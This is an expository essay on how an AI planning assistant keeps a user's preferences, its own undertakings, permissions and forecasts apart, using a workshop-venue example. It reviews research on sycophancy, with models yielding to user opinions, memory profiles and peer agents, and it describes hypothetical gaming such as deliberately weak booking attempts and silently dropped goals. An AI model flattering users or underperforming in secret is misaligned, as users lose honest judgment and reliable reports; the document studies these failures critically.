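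An assistant that says "we prefer the library" attributes the preference to itself as well as to the user. This will hardly matter to a caterer who only needs a delivery address, but a treasurer deciding whether to pay for the library may take it for a recommendation. "We're planning to use the library" is accurate for both listeners because it reports what Roberts calls a common goal, one that appears on every party's list of goals.

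### When acceptance does carry some endorsement

Accepting a preference arguably always involves some approval of it. Condoravdi and Lauer, building on work by the linguist Magdalena Kaufmann, observe that people can't give even disinterested advice while openly opposing it. For example, someone asked how to get into a building can't naturally say, "I don't want you to but just go through this door." If even a disinterested adviser has to avoid outright opposition, an assistant that agrees to do the job itself would seem to support the choice at least as much as the adviser does.

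But this support is slight. The same adviser can say, "Officially, you are not allowed to but just go through this door." The advice doesn't imply that the action is permitted, let alone that it is best. At most, the comparison suggests that an assistant that agrees to book the library finds the choice acceptable enough to act on. That is close to the weak sense of preference in Cadilhac and colleagues' rules.

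A better argument for endorsement is that an assistant can mislead the user, without saying anything false, by accepting a preference and not mentioning a problem the user doesn't know about. Suppose the assistant expects 60 people and has just read that the library's largest room holds 45, but answers only "All right, the library." The user will probably infer that the assistant knows of no serious problem. This inference is fair if both follow the convention, described by Walker, of showing disagreement as soon as possible. Schlöder and colleagues' default also supports it, because if a partner takes up proposals unless there is a reason not to, taking one up without comment suggests that there is no such reason.

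The implication is stronger if the user has asked for advice. It is also stronger if the assistant argued for the college the day before, because its "All right" may then sound as though the user's arguments had persuaded it.

However, the assistant can commit to acting on a preference without letting the user infer that it endorses the preference. It can say "I'll book the library, though the college would be better" without contradicting itself, but it can't say "I'll book the library, though I'm not going to." This suggests that the commitment is part of what the assistant has said, while the user infers the endorsement from the circumstances. Since one clause is enough to prevent that inference, the assistant is responsible for the misunderstanding if it knows of a serious problem and leaves the clause out.

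Once the assistant has stated its objection and the user has understood, it doesn't need to repeat the point with every booking form. But new information, such as registrations reaching 50, would give it a new reason to bring up the size of the room.

Declining to endorse the library also doesn't commit the assistant to the college. Schlöder and colleagues define rejecting a claim as refusing to commit to it, which is weaker than asserting its negation. They cite an example from Grice in which one person says X or Y will be elected and another answers, "That's not so; X or Y or Z will be elected." The second person isn't claiming that X and Y will both lose. Similarly, an assistant that has seen neither building can say "I wouldn't call the library the better venue", and the notes shouldn't record this as a judgment in favor of the college.

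### What the undertaking requires

An assistant that has undertaken to book the library has to do more than send one message. Condoravdi and Lauer give the example of someone whose effective preference is to be at the airport at noon tomorrow. That preference affects a series of choices, such as setting an alarm, getting up when it rings and taking the train instead of the bus. The assistant likewise has to find the right form, send it in time, check for a confirmation and follow up if none arrives.

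The assistant also has to make a real attempt. Schlöder and colleagues point out that "she wants to go out, but chooses not to" sounds ordinary, while "she intends to go out, but chooses not to" sounds very odd. An assistant that favors the college can't send the library a vague request just before the deadline and then report that the library was unavailable. Its judgment about the venues may affect what it tells the user, but it has to try just as hard to get the library as it would if it favored the library itself.

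If the assistant runs into a problem with an accepted goal, it has to tell the user. In Roberts's theory, an accepted goal comes off the list once it is found to be impracticable. The list is public, so the assistant's private conclusion isn't enough to remove the goal. If the assistant silently gives up on the library, the user will still be counting on the booking and may print the address on the invitations. The assistant should also report problems it might still overcome, such as a price rise or an early deadline, while the user has time to choose differently.

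The undertaking has limits even when nobody states them. Roberts treats all goals as conditional and as ranked against other goals. A teacher who tells a student to finish their homework doesn't expect the student to harm anyone to do it. Similarly, an agreement to book the library doesn't require the assistant to lie about the group's size to get a discount. It also doesn't extend to next year's workshop unless the user says so.

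Ordinary trade-offs are harder. As a first method, Roberts suggests comparing outcomes by the highest-ranked goal and using lower-ranked goals only to break ties. Suppose the user ranks staying within 8,000 euros above using the library, and the library would bring the total to 8,001. The method would reject the library over one euro, although the user might gladly pay it. Roberts calls the method crude and leaves the details to the philosophy of action. The assistant should report the extra cost and let the user decide.

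### Having permission to act

A user can express a preference without authorizing the assistant to act on it. For example, the user may want the library but not want the assistant to pay for it yet. Conversely, a user who says "Book whichever venue you like, up to 2,000 euros" has authorized a booking without expressing a preference between the venues.

An assistant can also undertake to do something without being authorized to do it, or be authorized without undertaking it. If the assistant says "I'll book it as soon as the treasurer approves", it has undertaken to do something that it isn't yet allowed to do. If the user says "You can reserve a second room if you want", the assistant has permission to reserve the room but no duty to. In Roberts's analysis of a similar case, a hostess who tells a guest to have a cookie proposes that he eat one if he wishes, but doesn't oblige him to.

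An instruction can authorize only what the speaker has the power to permit. Condoravdi and Lauer argue that imperatives don't create obligations by their grammar alone. An order creates one because the speaker already has authority over the listener. Similarly, if every payment needs the treasurer's approval, a user who says "Book the library" tells the assistant what they want done but can't authorize a deposit.

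Later messages often narrow earlier ones without cancelling them. In Condoravdi and Lauer's example, a parent says "Stay inside all day!" and later "Okay, go outside and play in the afternoon!" The first instruction still covers the morning. If the user says "Book the library" and then "Don't pay anything before Thursday", the assistant should keep both messages. Otherwise it may pay too early or forget to make the booking.

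The workshop notes therefore need three entries where "library agreed" might have seemed enough:

| Entry | Whose it is | Content | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | the user's | The library over the college | The user's preference changes |
| Undertaking | the assistant's | To request a booking for this workshop | The booking is confirmed, the user releases the assistant, or the assistant reports that it can't be done |
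| Authorization | given by the user with the treasurer's approval | To pay a deposit of up to 500 euros | The deposit is paid or either of them withdraws permission |

With separate entries, a change to one doesn't silently change the others. If the treasurer withdraws approval, for example, the assistant has to stop before paying, but the user still wants the library.

### What developers ask of their assistants

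OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, covers cases in which the assistant disagrees with a user's choice. The February 2025 version says that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything" and may politely push back when a request runs counter to the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. An assistant that follows this rule can object to the library and then book it.

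The Model Spec also limits whose decisions count through a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules take priority over the instructions of developers who build products with its models, and developers' instructions take priority over users'. For assistants that act on a user's behalf, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a balance between filling in details the user left out and carefully controlling real-world side effects. Choosing a start time for a draft agenda would be such a detail. Paying a non-refundable deposit has a side effect the user can't easily undo, so a general remark about liking the library is a poor basis for it.

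*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. The constitution compares good conduct to that of a conscientious professional, who gives honest opinions, points out when a course of action seems mistaken, and then respects the decision of whoever is entitled to make it. Such a professional also stays within what they have been asked and authorized to do. Under the constitution, if Claude won't do all of a task, it should be open about this and not pass off a deliberately weaker result as its best work.

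Neither company's rules require the assistant to change its assessment because the user has made a decision. Under both, it could say, "I'd choose the college because its rooms are larger, but I'll request the library as you asked. The deposit is 400 euros and non-refundable. May I pay it?"

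## Keeping the assistant's judgment apart from the user's wishes

An assistant that says "I'd choose the college, but I'll request the library" has to remember both its own opinion and what it agreed to do. The booking may take weeks, and the user will probably praise the library several more times before it is settled. If each remark shifts the assistant's opinion a little, the user ends up without an independent opinion, even though nobody has given the assistant a reason to change its mind.

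### Four kinds of judgment

Some judgments should change when the user's wishes change, and others shouldn't.

| Kind | Example | How the user's wishes bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | The college's largest room seats 120 | Not at all |
| Forecast | More than 50 people will probably come | Only if a wish leads somebody to act |
| Assessment against the user's goals | The college suits the user's plans better | They set the standard |
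| Assessment by another standard | The college is more convenient for people who come by train | Not at all |

Suppose the assistant thinks the college suits the user's plans better because its rooms are larger. The user then explains that the workshop is mainly a reunion and that nobody will mind a crowded room. The assistant should revise its assessment, perhaps even in favor of the library, because it had misunderstood the user's goal. But the explanation gives it no reason to believe that the library has more seats, that a large turnout is less likely or that the library is closer to the station.

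The assistant should therefore write down which standard it is using. After the user explains about the reunion, "more convenient for people who come by train" can stay in the notes, but a plain "better" would look like a mistake.

### Writing a judgment down

The assistant didn't always expect 60 people. Before registration opened, it thought a turnout above 50 unlikely, and its notes contained this entry:

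| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | The assistant's forecast: more than 50 people will attend on the day |
| Confidence | 30% |
| Reasons | About three in ten similar events at the university drew more than 50 |
| Date | 2 March, before registration opened |
| What would change it | Registration figures, or news of a clashing event |

The content has to be precise enough for someone to check afterwards, so "a good turnout" is too vague. Without the confidence, a colleague would read the entry as a prediction that more than 50 people will come, although the assistant thinks this is unlikely. The reasons show the user where to object. If the similar events were all lectures, for example, the user can point out that workshops attract different people. The date shows which evidence the assistant had seen.

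The last field lists what would change the forecast, which gives the assistant something to check besides the forecast itself. Otherwise, an assistant that rereads its own forecast may stick to it simply because it is there. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, or no advice, and asked again. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when the researchers had hidden it.

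### Evidence and wishes

Evidence from the user should move the assistant's judgment, and a bare wish should not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving the new information if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false.

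Suppose the user writes, "I would love a full room." The user would be just as likely to write this before a small workshop as before a large one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, and the forecast stays at 30%.

Two weeks later the user forwards a registration report showing that 25 people signed up in the first week. Suppose that 80% of events with more than 50 participants have such a busy first week, compared with 20% of smaller events. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so the new odds are 0.43 × 4 = 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71 / 2.71, or about 63%. The user sent both messages, but only the report contained information about attendance.

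A quiet first week should also have moved the forecast, lowering it to about 10%, because its likelihood ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Before opening the report, the assistant should have put the probability of a busy week at 38%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10%, or about 30%, the forecast it already had.

This always holds for someone who follows Bayes' rule. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to detect belief entrenchment, a tendency to update in favor of what one already leans towards, whatever the evidence. The same check would catch an assistant whose forecasts nearly always rise after a talk with a hopeful user, even if each rise looks reasonable by itself.

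A wish can also affect the outcome by changing what the user does. If the user wants a full room and invites two more departments, the assistant should raise its attendance forecast because of the invitations. If it has heard only the wish, it can ask whether the user plans to invite more people.

### When the user's confidence is itself evidence

Now suppose the user reads the 63% forecast and answers, "I know these people. We won't get more than 50." The user gives no figures or reasons, but has run the workshop for years, while the assistant has never met the participants. If the user made the same prediction ahead of 75% of the past workshops that drew 50 or fewer people and 25% of those that drew more, the likelihood ratio for a turnout above 50 is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. The odds fall from 1.71 to 0.57, and the forecast falls from 63% to 36%.

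The assistant may not know whether the user's confidence rests on real knowledge. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a formula for such cases. If the statement would tell the listener nothing when the speaker lacks that knowledge, the new belief is a weighted average:

new belief = t × (belief under full trust) + (1 − t) × old belief

Here t is the probability, after hearing the statement, that it reflects real knowledge. If t is 0.5, the assistant's forecast becomes 0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × 63%, or about 50%.

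The user wants the library, but only if no more than 50 people come, so they have a motive to predict a small turnout even when a large one is likely. The more this motive explains their prediction, the closer its likelihood ratio is to 1, and the weaker the prediction is as evidence of turnout.

The assistant also mustn't count the same evidence twice. If the user's confidence comes from the registration report, the forecast already includes that evidence. The confidence may even come from the assistant. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain after they talked with agreeable models. An assistant that encouraged the user's optimism last week would learn nothing about attendance from hearing it again this week. Asking "What makes you think so?" is usually the quickest way to find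 out where the user's confidence comes from.

Ignoring the user would be a mistake too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models tried to repair answers that researchers had deliberately damaged. User feedback raised a large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) leave open how much weight a user's stated confidence or expertise deserves, because it depends on the system's role and the stakes. For a recurring workshop, the user's past predictions are a reasonable guide to how much weight to give.

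### Yielding without a reason

Sycophancy is yielding to the user's views or wishes without a reason. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives three conditions for it: the user reveals a belief, preference or view of themselves, the response moves towards it, and accuracy or independent reasoning suffers as a result. Booking the library because the user wants it meets only the first two, so it isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, similarly count agreement as a failure only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

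In the workshop notes, sycophancy is a failure to keep the user's preference separate from the assistant's judgment. The user's entry records a preference for the library, and the assistant's entry records its view that the college is more practical. After some friendly conversation, the assistant changes its own entry to "both venues are about equally practical" without adding any reasons. When a judgment or the confidence in it changes but the recorded reasons don't, somebody should find out why.

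Experimenters can't simply compare a model's answers before and after the user gives an opinion, because the opinion may be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore used three versions of each prompt. One contained no opinion, one attributed an opinion to a named third person, and one attributed the same opinion to the user. The models estimated how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behavior was acceptable in a given country.

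GPT-4o mini's log-odds moved by 0.398 towards the user's opinion. They also moved by 0.323 when the opinion was a third person's, so someone who only compared the model's answers before and after hearing the user's opinion would have wrongly attributed the whole shift to sycophancy. The remaining 0.075 is the extra effect of the opinion being the user's, and it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. This extra effect was similarly small for Claude Haiku 4.5, but for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, it corresponds to a ratio of about 3.2. The words "I believe" had nearly as much influence on that model as the registration report should have on the workshop forecast. The method assumes that the user knows no more than the third person, which wouldn't be true of the workshop.

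Atwell and colleagues also had the models estimate the quantities in Bayes' rule, and used these estimates to calculate what each model's answer should have been. Sycophancy increased the error when a model had already moved too far in response to the evidence. When the model had moved too little, sycophancy usually reduced the error, but only by accident.

Shapira and colleagues tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim in favor of a plausible wrong answer. The models followed this claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or a lookup tool.

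The models were also about equally likely to follow the user's mistake when told that only a private grader would see the answer. This counts against the idea that models yield mainly to win the user's approval. They may instead give the user's word too much weight as evidence, which is still not a good reason to yield.

*Pander Score* measures smaller shifts. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 factual claims, in which users seemed to believe or doubt the claim to different degrees but offered no new evidence. A score of 20 means that the support a model expresses moves a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief, measured in log-odds. Some prompts were conversational, and others gave the model a task that took the claim for granted. The researchers tested 18 models, and these are the results for six leading ones in August 2026:

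| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Other language models judged how much support each answer expressed. The choice of judge hardly affected how the models ranked but changed their instruction scores by 6 to 34 points, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

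Training may be part of the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favor agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge that graded its answers for these values. For social harmony, the judge's instructions were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values.

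### Moving too little

An assistant that never changes its mind avoids sycophancy, but it is no use to a user with a registration report. In another test, Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had got wrong and suggestions that would have corrected them. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus looked much less sycophantic with users, but it also ignored most of the trustworthy source's corrections. System prompts that warned the models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

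Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models and measured separately how often they gave up right answers under pressure and how often they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. If a model's first answer was right, the simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with supporting evidence. The four models gave up 17% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones after reading the note. The same note worked less well when the user presented it as their own opinion. For Qwen3-8B, the correction rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%.

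Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when it saw the evidence. Training the models both to resist pressure and to correct their mistakes reduced this conflict but did not remove it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports a similar resistance to feedback in larger models, including Claude 3.7, but does not find that the models' confidence or the complexity of the reasoning explains it.

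The same model can be too reluctant to change its answer in some cases and too ready in others. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tended to keep their earlier answers when they could see them, yet gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice and more than Bayes' rule allows.

Models misjudge the strength of evidence even when no user is involved. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, then asked how likely the hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate, by a standard measure, than answering 50% every time. The models also tended to overreact to individual results. Training an open model to state accurate probabilities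 largely corrected the problem.

An assistant's forecast of 63% may be less precise than it looks. If the assistant records its forecasts and their outcomes, the user can see how often its 60% forecasts came true.

### Personal profiles and memory

Assistants that remember their users have more chances to confuse the user's wishes with their own judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, with or without a paragraph describing the user. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't explain the increase. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the profile's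 effect fell to about 4 points.

Real users' histories had more varied effects. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and had five models give advice about personal conflicts. Memory profiles built from the conversations increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1.

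*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a record omits the assistant's judgment. Simulated users defended a mistaken view in one conversation, and a model later answered a question on which that view would mislead it. On moral questions it could otherwise answer correctly, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer in 5.7% of cases when it had the whole conversation, and in 41.2% when it had only notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. The notes tended to preserve what the user believed and omit the assistant's correction.

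Bensal and colleagues got Mem0 to include the assistant's messages by labelling them as the user's. This halved the rate, but the notes then often presented the mistake and its correction as conflicting opinions of the user. To prevent both problems, the notes would have to attribute the assistant's judgment to the assistant.

### Conformity among AI agents

If several agents share the planning, with one handling rooms and another catering, they can influence one another's judgments as well as the user's. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the answers of seven other participants, all of whom gave the same wrong answer. The models dropped their own answer for the majority's in 13.3% of cases. This rose to 16.7% when the others were said to belong to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were said to belong to another. Even an arbitrary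 division into Group Blue and Group Green reduced conformity with the other group to 4.2%.

People are much less likely to conform when one other participant gives the right answer, but such a dissenter didn't reliably help the models. Conformity hardly changed when the dissenter came from the majority's group, and it rose to 21.4% when the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found a stronger effect of dissent in an experiment without such groups, where conformity jumped when the last of six other agents joined the majority. Having the models reason before answering seems safer than relying on a dissenter. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, it halved conformity to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects.

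Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence if they share a source. If the catering agent expects 60 people because it read the assistant's notes, its forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't raise the assistant's confidence. Each agent should therefore record its forecast and reasons before it sees the others'.

### When to voice a judgment

The assistant should volunteer a judgment when it could change a decision the user is about to make. The user prefers the library only if no more than 50 people come. A 30% chance of a larger crowd gives the user little reason to reconsider, but at 63% the condition will probably fail, and the assistant should say so as soon as it has read the report.

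An assistant can easily leave out its own judgment when it follows instructions. Every model that Botas and colleagues tested went along with claims more readily in a task than in a discussion. Suppose the user writes, "There will be 40 of us, so draft the lunch order." An assistant that expects 60 can draft the order for 40 and add, "Based on registrations, I expect about 60. Do you want to check before I send it?"

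A model should question a doubtful premise when somebody will be worse off for believing it. If a doctor says that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge, a model that disagrees should say so. But Botas and colleagues see nothing wrong with writing one-sided talking points for someone preparing to defend school uniforms in a debate. A model can also speak up without refusing the task. In one of their examples, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign that the user had asked for but corrected an exaggerated health statistic on it.

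A user's manner doesn't reliably show whether they need to hear a doubt. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, models working without any profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

Once the user has heard the forecast, a change from 63% to 65% doesn't justify another message. But the assistant should repeat its forecast before a payment the user can't recover, or when someone who hasn't heard it, such as the treasurer, is about to rely on it.

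Other judgments can stay in the notes. The assistant may think a reunion is a poor use of the budget, but if the user hasn't asked and the spending is theirs to decide, it has little reason to bring this up. It should still keep the entry unchanged and answer honestly if the user asks.

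## Disagreements, stated and hidden

When the assistant tells the user that more than 50 people will come (p), the user may answer, "No, they won't." In Farkas and Bruce's model of this dispute, the assistant's list of commitments now contains p, the user's contains its negation ¬p, and the common ground contains neither.

As with the budget, the same "no" would have caused no trouble in reply to a question. The table shows both conversations, with s as the common ground throughout.

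| Stage | Assistant's list | User's list | Table | Projected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks, "Will more than 50 come?" | empty | empty | the question | {s ∪ {p}, s ∪ {¬p}} |
| The user answers "no" | empty | ¬p | the question and the answer | {s ∪ {¬p}} |
| Instead, the assistant states that more than 50 will come | p | empty | the statement | {s ∪ {p}} |
| The user answers "no" | p | ¬p | the statement and the denial | empty |
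| They agree to disagree | p | ¬p | empty | {s} |

Answering "no" to a yes/no question leaves one possible future for the common ground, but answering "no" to a statement leaves none. Farkas and Bruce call this a crisis. It can be friendly, but the parties can't settle the issue just by adding more claims.

A denial may concern only part of a statement. In one of Farkas and Bruce's examples, one person says "Mary ordered chicken yesterday" and another replies "No, it was beef." Both speakers are still committed to the claim that Mary ordered something yesterday. Similarly, if the assistant says that 60 people will stay all day and the user answers "No, only for the morning", the notes should show a dispute about the afternoon and agreement about the number of people.

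### Agreeing to disagree

The planners may decide that attendance isn't worth arguing about any longer. In the model, agreeing to disagree removes both sentences from the Table and leaves each claim on its owner's list. One party proposes it, perhaps by saying "Let's not pursue this further", and the other has to consent, so the dispute is still open if the assistant merely changes the subject.

Each party still has to be consistent with its own claim. If the user later asks for a second coffee station because 70 people will need one, the assistant can point out the contradiction.

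However, neither party to a disagreement may treat its own side as settled. In Farkas and Bruce's example, two people have agreed to disagree about whether Sam is home. The one who has claimed all along that he is home still can't properly say "Since Sam is home, the children are not alone", because what a speaker takes for granted has to be in the common ground, and the speaker's own commitment isn't enough.

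For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't write "Since more than 50 are coming, book the large room." It can write "I expect more than 50, so I would book the large room", which presents the forecast as the assistant's own, or "If more than 50 come, we'll need the large room", which the user can also accept. Likewise, the user shouldn't write "Since it's a small group, the library will do."

The wording matters most when the message goes to someone who didn't see the disagreement. An agent that handles room bookings would read "since more than 50 are coming" as an agreed fact, and the user might not learn of the mistake until the bill arrived.

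### What would settle a dispute

| What the dispute is about | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Whether the library's largest room holds 45 people or 60 | A call to the library |
| A forecast | Whether more than 50 people will come | The day itself; registrations can only change the odds |
| Values | Whether to spend 500 euros on a hot lunch or on students' train fares | A compromise, or a decision by whoever controls the money |
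| The meaning of a word | Whether helpers count as "participants" | A definition chosen for the purpose |
| A plan | Whether to book the library or the college | A choice, often after settling another dispute that it depends on |

People can waste a lot of time by mistaking one kind of disagreement for another. The planners may compare the two buildings for an hour when they disagree about attendance. To check whether they do, each can say which venue it would choose if the other were right about attendance. The user wants the library only if no more than 50 people come, so the user would switch to the college if the other planner were right. Better evidence about attendance might therefore help, but more talk about the buildings won't.

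Even the attendance dispute may not be a real disagreement. If the user is counting only people who stay all day and the assistant is counting everyone who registers, including speakers and helpers, 40 and 60 could both be right. The planners can check by restating their claims without the word "participants". If the conflict disappears, they disagreed only about how to use the word.

People may often fail to notice such differences. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,800 Americans to compare animals or politicians, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They asked every question twice to separate real differences between people from careless answers. Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people chosen at random agreed only about half the time. Marti and colleagues estimate that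 even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct variants of meaning in the population. Participants also overestimated how often others would agree with them.

These results probably overstate how much trouble differences in word meaning cause in practice. Two people can disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins and still point to the same bird. In planning, a difference in meaning matters when it changes what somebody does, such as how many lunches they order.

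A definition can settle a dispute for one purpose without settling it for others. Marti and colleagues mention that the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato counts as a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. The ruling determined what importers paid, but botanists could still call the tomato a fruit. The planners can likewise count helpers as participants for the lunch order and leave them out of the report to the university.

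### Taking a claim back

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, looks for rules that allow reasonable retractions and prevent disruptive ones. Retraction has to be possible because a person who never withdraws anything can't learn from an argument, and because a successful discussion ends with one side giving up either its claim or its doubt. But too much freedom to withdraw would make discussion pointless, since nobody can build an argument on a premise that the other side may take back at any moment.

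Krabbe's rules for withdrawing a commitment depend on the kind of commitment. The first distinction is between claims the party asserted, and so has to defend, and claims it only conceded.

| Commitment | Workshop example | Can the party withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "More than 50 will come" | Yes, and it needn't explain why |
| Free concession | "All right, let's say the registration form is accurate" | Yes, without explanation, if the discussion is fairly relaxed |
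| Presumption | The university's published room sizes are correct | Only if it can justify doing so |
| Fixed concession | Both have agreed to plan within 8,000 euros | Not without leaving this discussion and starting another |

Withdrawing one claim can affect others. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the fine skating weather will last because, according to John, the almanac forecasts it. Olga asks what good the almanac is, and Peter drops it and cites the weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted, but this is now irrelevant because Peter relied on John only for what was in the almanac.

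Krabbe therefore proposes that when a party withdraws a reason, it also withdraws any reasons it gave to support that one and any that worked only in combination with it. The party remains committed to the conclusion but needs a new argument for it. Suppose the assistant has argued that more than 50 people will come because 25 registered in the first week and busy first weeks usually precede large events. The user then finds that the form recorded everyone twice. The assistant has to withdraw the figure of 25 and the argument that relied on it. It is still committed to its forecast, so it should either find better support or withdraw the forecast too.

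Applied strictly, the rule also removes the claim about busy first weeks. This makes sense in a debate, where removing the claim stops Olga from asking about John. Planning notes can keep it, since nobody has questioned it and next year's organizers may find it useful.

Two further rules stop a party from withdrawing claims selectively. First, a party can't deny its opponent a premise that it still uses itself. If the assistant cites the registration form to support its forecast, it can't call the form unreliable when the user points to the cancellations on it. Second, a party that accepts every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones, has to accept the conclusion or withdraw a premise. This second rule is too strict for most forecasts. The user can accept that busy first weeks *usually* precede large events and still think this year is an exception, but they should say why.

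Krabbe expects the rules for withdrawing a statement to vary with the kind of conversation. People deliberating about what to do can change their minds fairly freely, while an inquiry into what is true needs stricter rules. Promises are harder to withdraw than most statements. Someone who promised to be home at six for dinner with guests needs a serious reason to call and say they will be back at ten.

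Krabbe lets a party withdraw an assertion without explanation, since withdrawing it concedes the point to the opponent. This rule suits AI assistants badly because a language model may also give in to please the user, and an unexplained retraction doesn't show whether it did. The assistant should therefore record why it withdrew the assertion, even if nobody asks.

Assistants can also fail to withdraw wrong claims. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) proposes separate measures for the two failures. Retraction recall is the share of a model's wrong answers that it retracts, and retraction precision is the share of its retractions where the answer was wrong. An assistant that retracted every answer would have perfect recall but poor precision.

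### Ways to proceed without a retraction

Often neither planner has to back down, because they can agree on a test. For example, they could plan for more than 50 people if at least 45 have registered by 1 May. They should choose the threshold before they see the number, because afterwards each would be tempted to interpret the result in its own favor. The test only settles which figure they plan for, and the final turnout may still prove either of them right.

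Someone with authority can also decide. If the treasurer chooses the large room, the planners have to book it, but the decision isn't evidence about attendance. The notes should record "large room, decided by the treasurer on 5 April" and leave both forecasts unchanged. Otherwise a later reader may conclude that the user came to expect a crowd.

The user and the assistant can also choose a plan that works whichever of them is right. Suppose lunches cost 12 euros each if ordered now and 14 euros if added later, up to two days before the workshop. They can order 40 now and add 20 later if registrations keep rising. If 60 people come, this costs 760 euros, only 40 euros more than ordering 60 now. If 40 come, it saves the 240 euros that 20 extra lunches would have cost. Both can accept this plan without agreeing on a forecast, as long as they will know more two days before the workshop than they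 do now.

Finally, they can leave the matter open. This is reasonable while nothing depends on it, but the library may require a final answer by 20 April. In Farkas and Bruce's model, agreeing to disagree removes the issue from the Table, so the planners would no longer see it there as unresolved. They therefore need to put a date in their notes for returning to it.

### Mapping the reasons

Lists of commitments record who claims what, but not why. In 1970, Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed a notation that also records the reasons, which they called an issue-based information system, or IBIS. An issue is a question the group has to answer, a position is a possible answer, and arguments support or oppose positions. Later versions also mark each position as chosen, rejected or undecided.

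| Element | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Which venue should we book? | open |
| Position | The old library | undecided |
| Argument for | The group first met there | |
| Argument against | Its largest room holds only 45 people | |
| Position | The college | undecided |
| Argument for | Its rooms are larger | |
| Argument against | It has no connection with the group | |
| Position | The grand hotel | rejected |
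| Argument against | It is over budget | |

Disputing an argument can raise a new issue. The size of the library's room matters only if more than 45 people come, so the planners would add the issue "How many people will come?" and list their estimates as positions.

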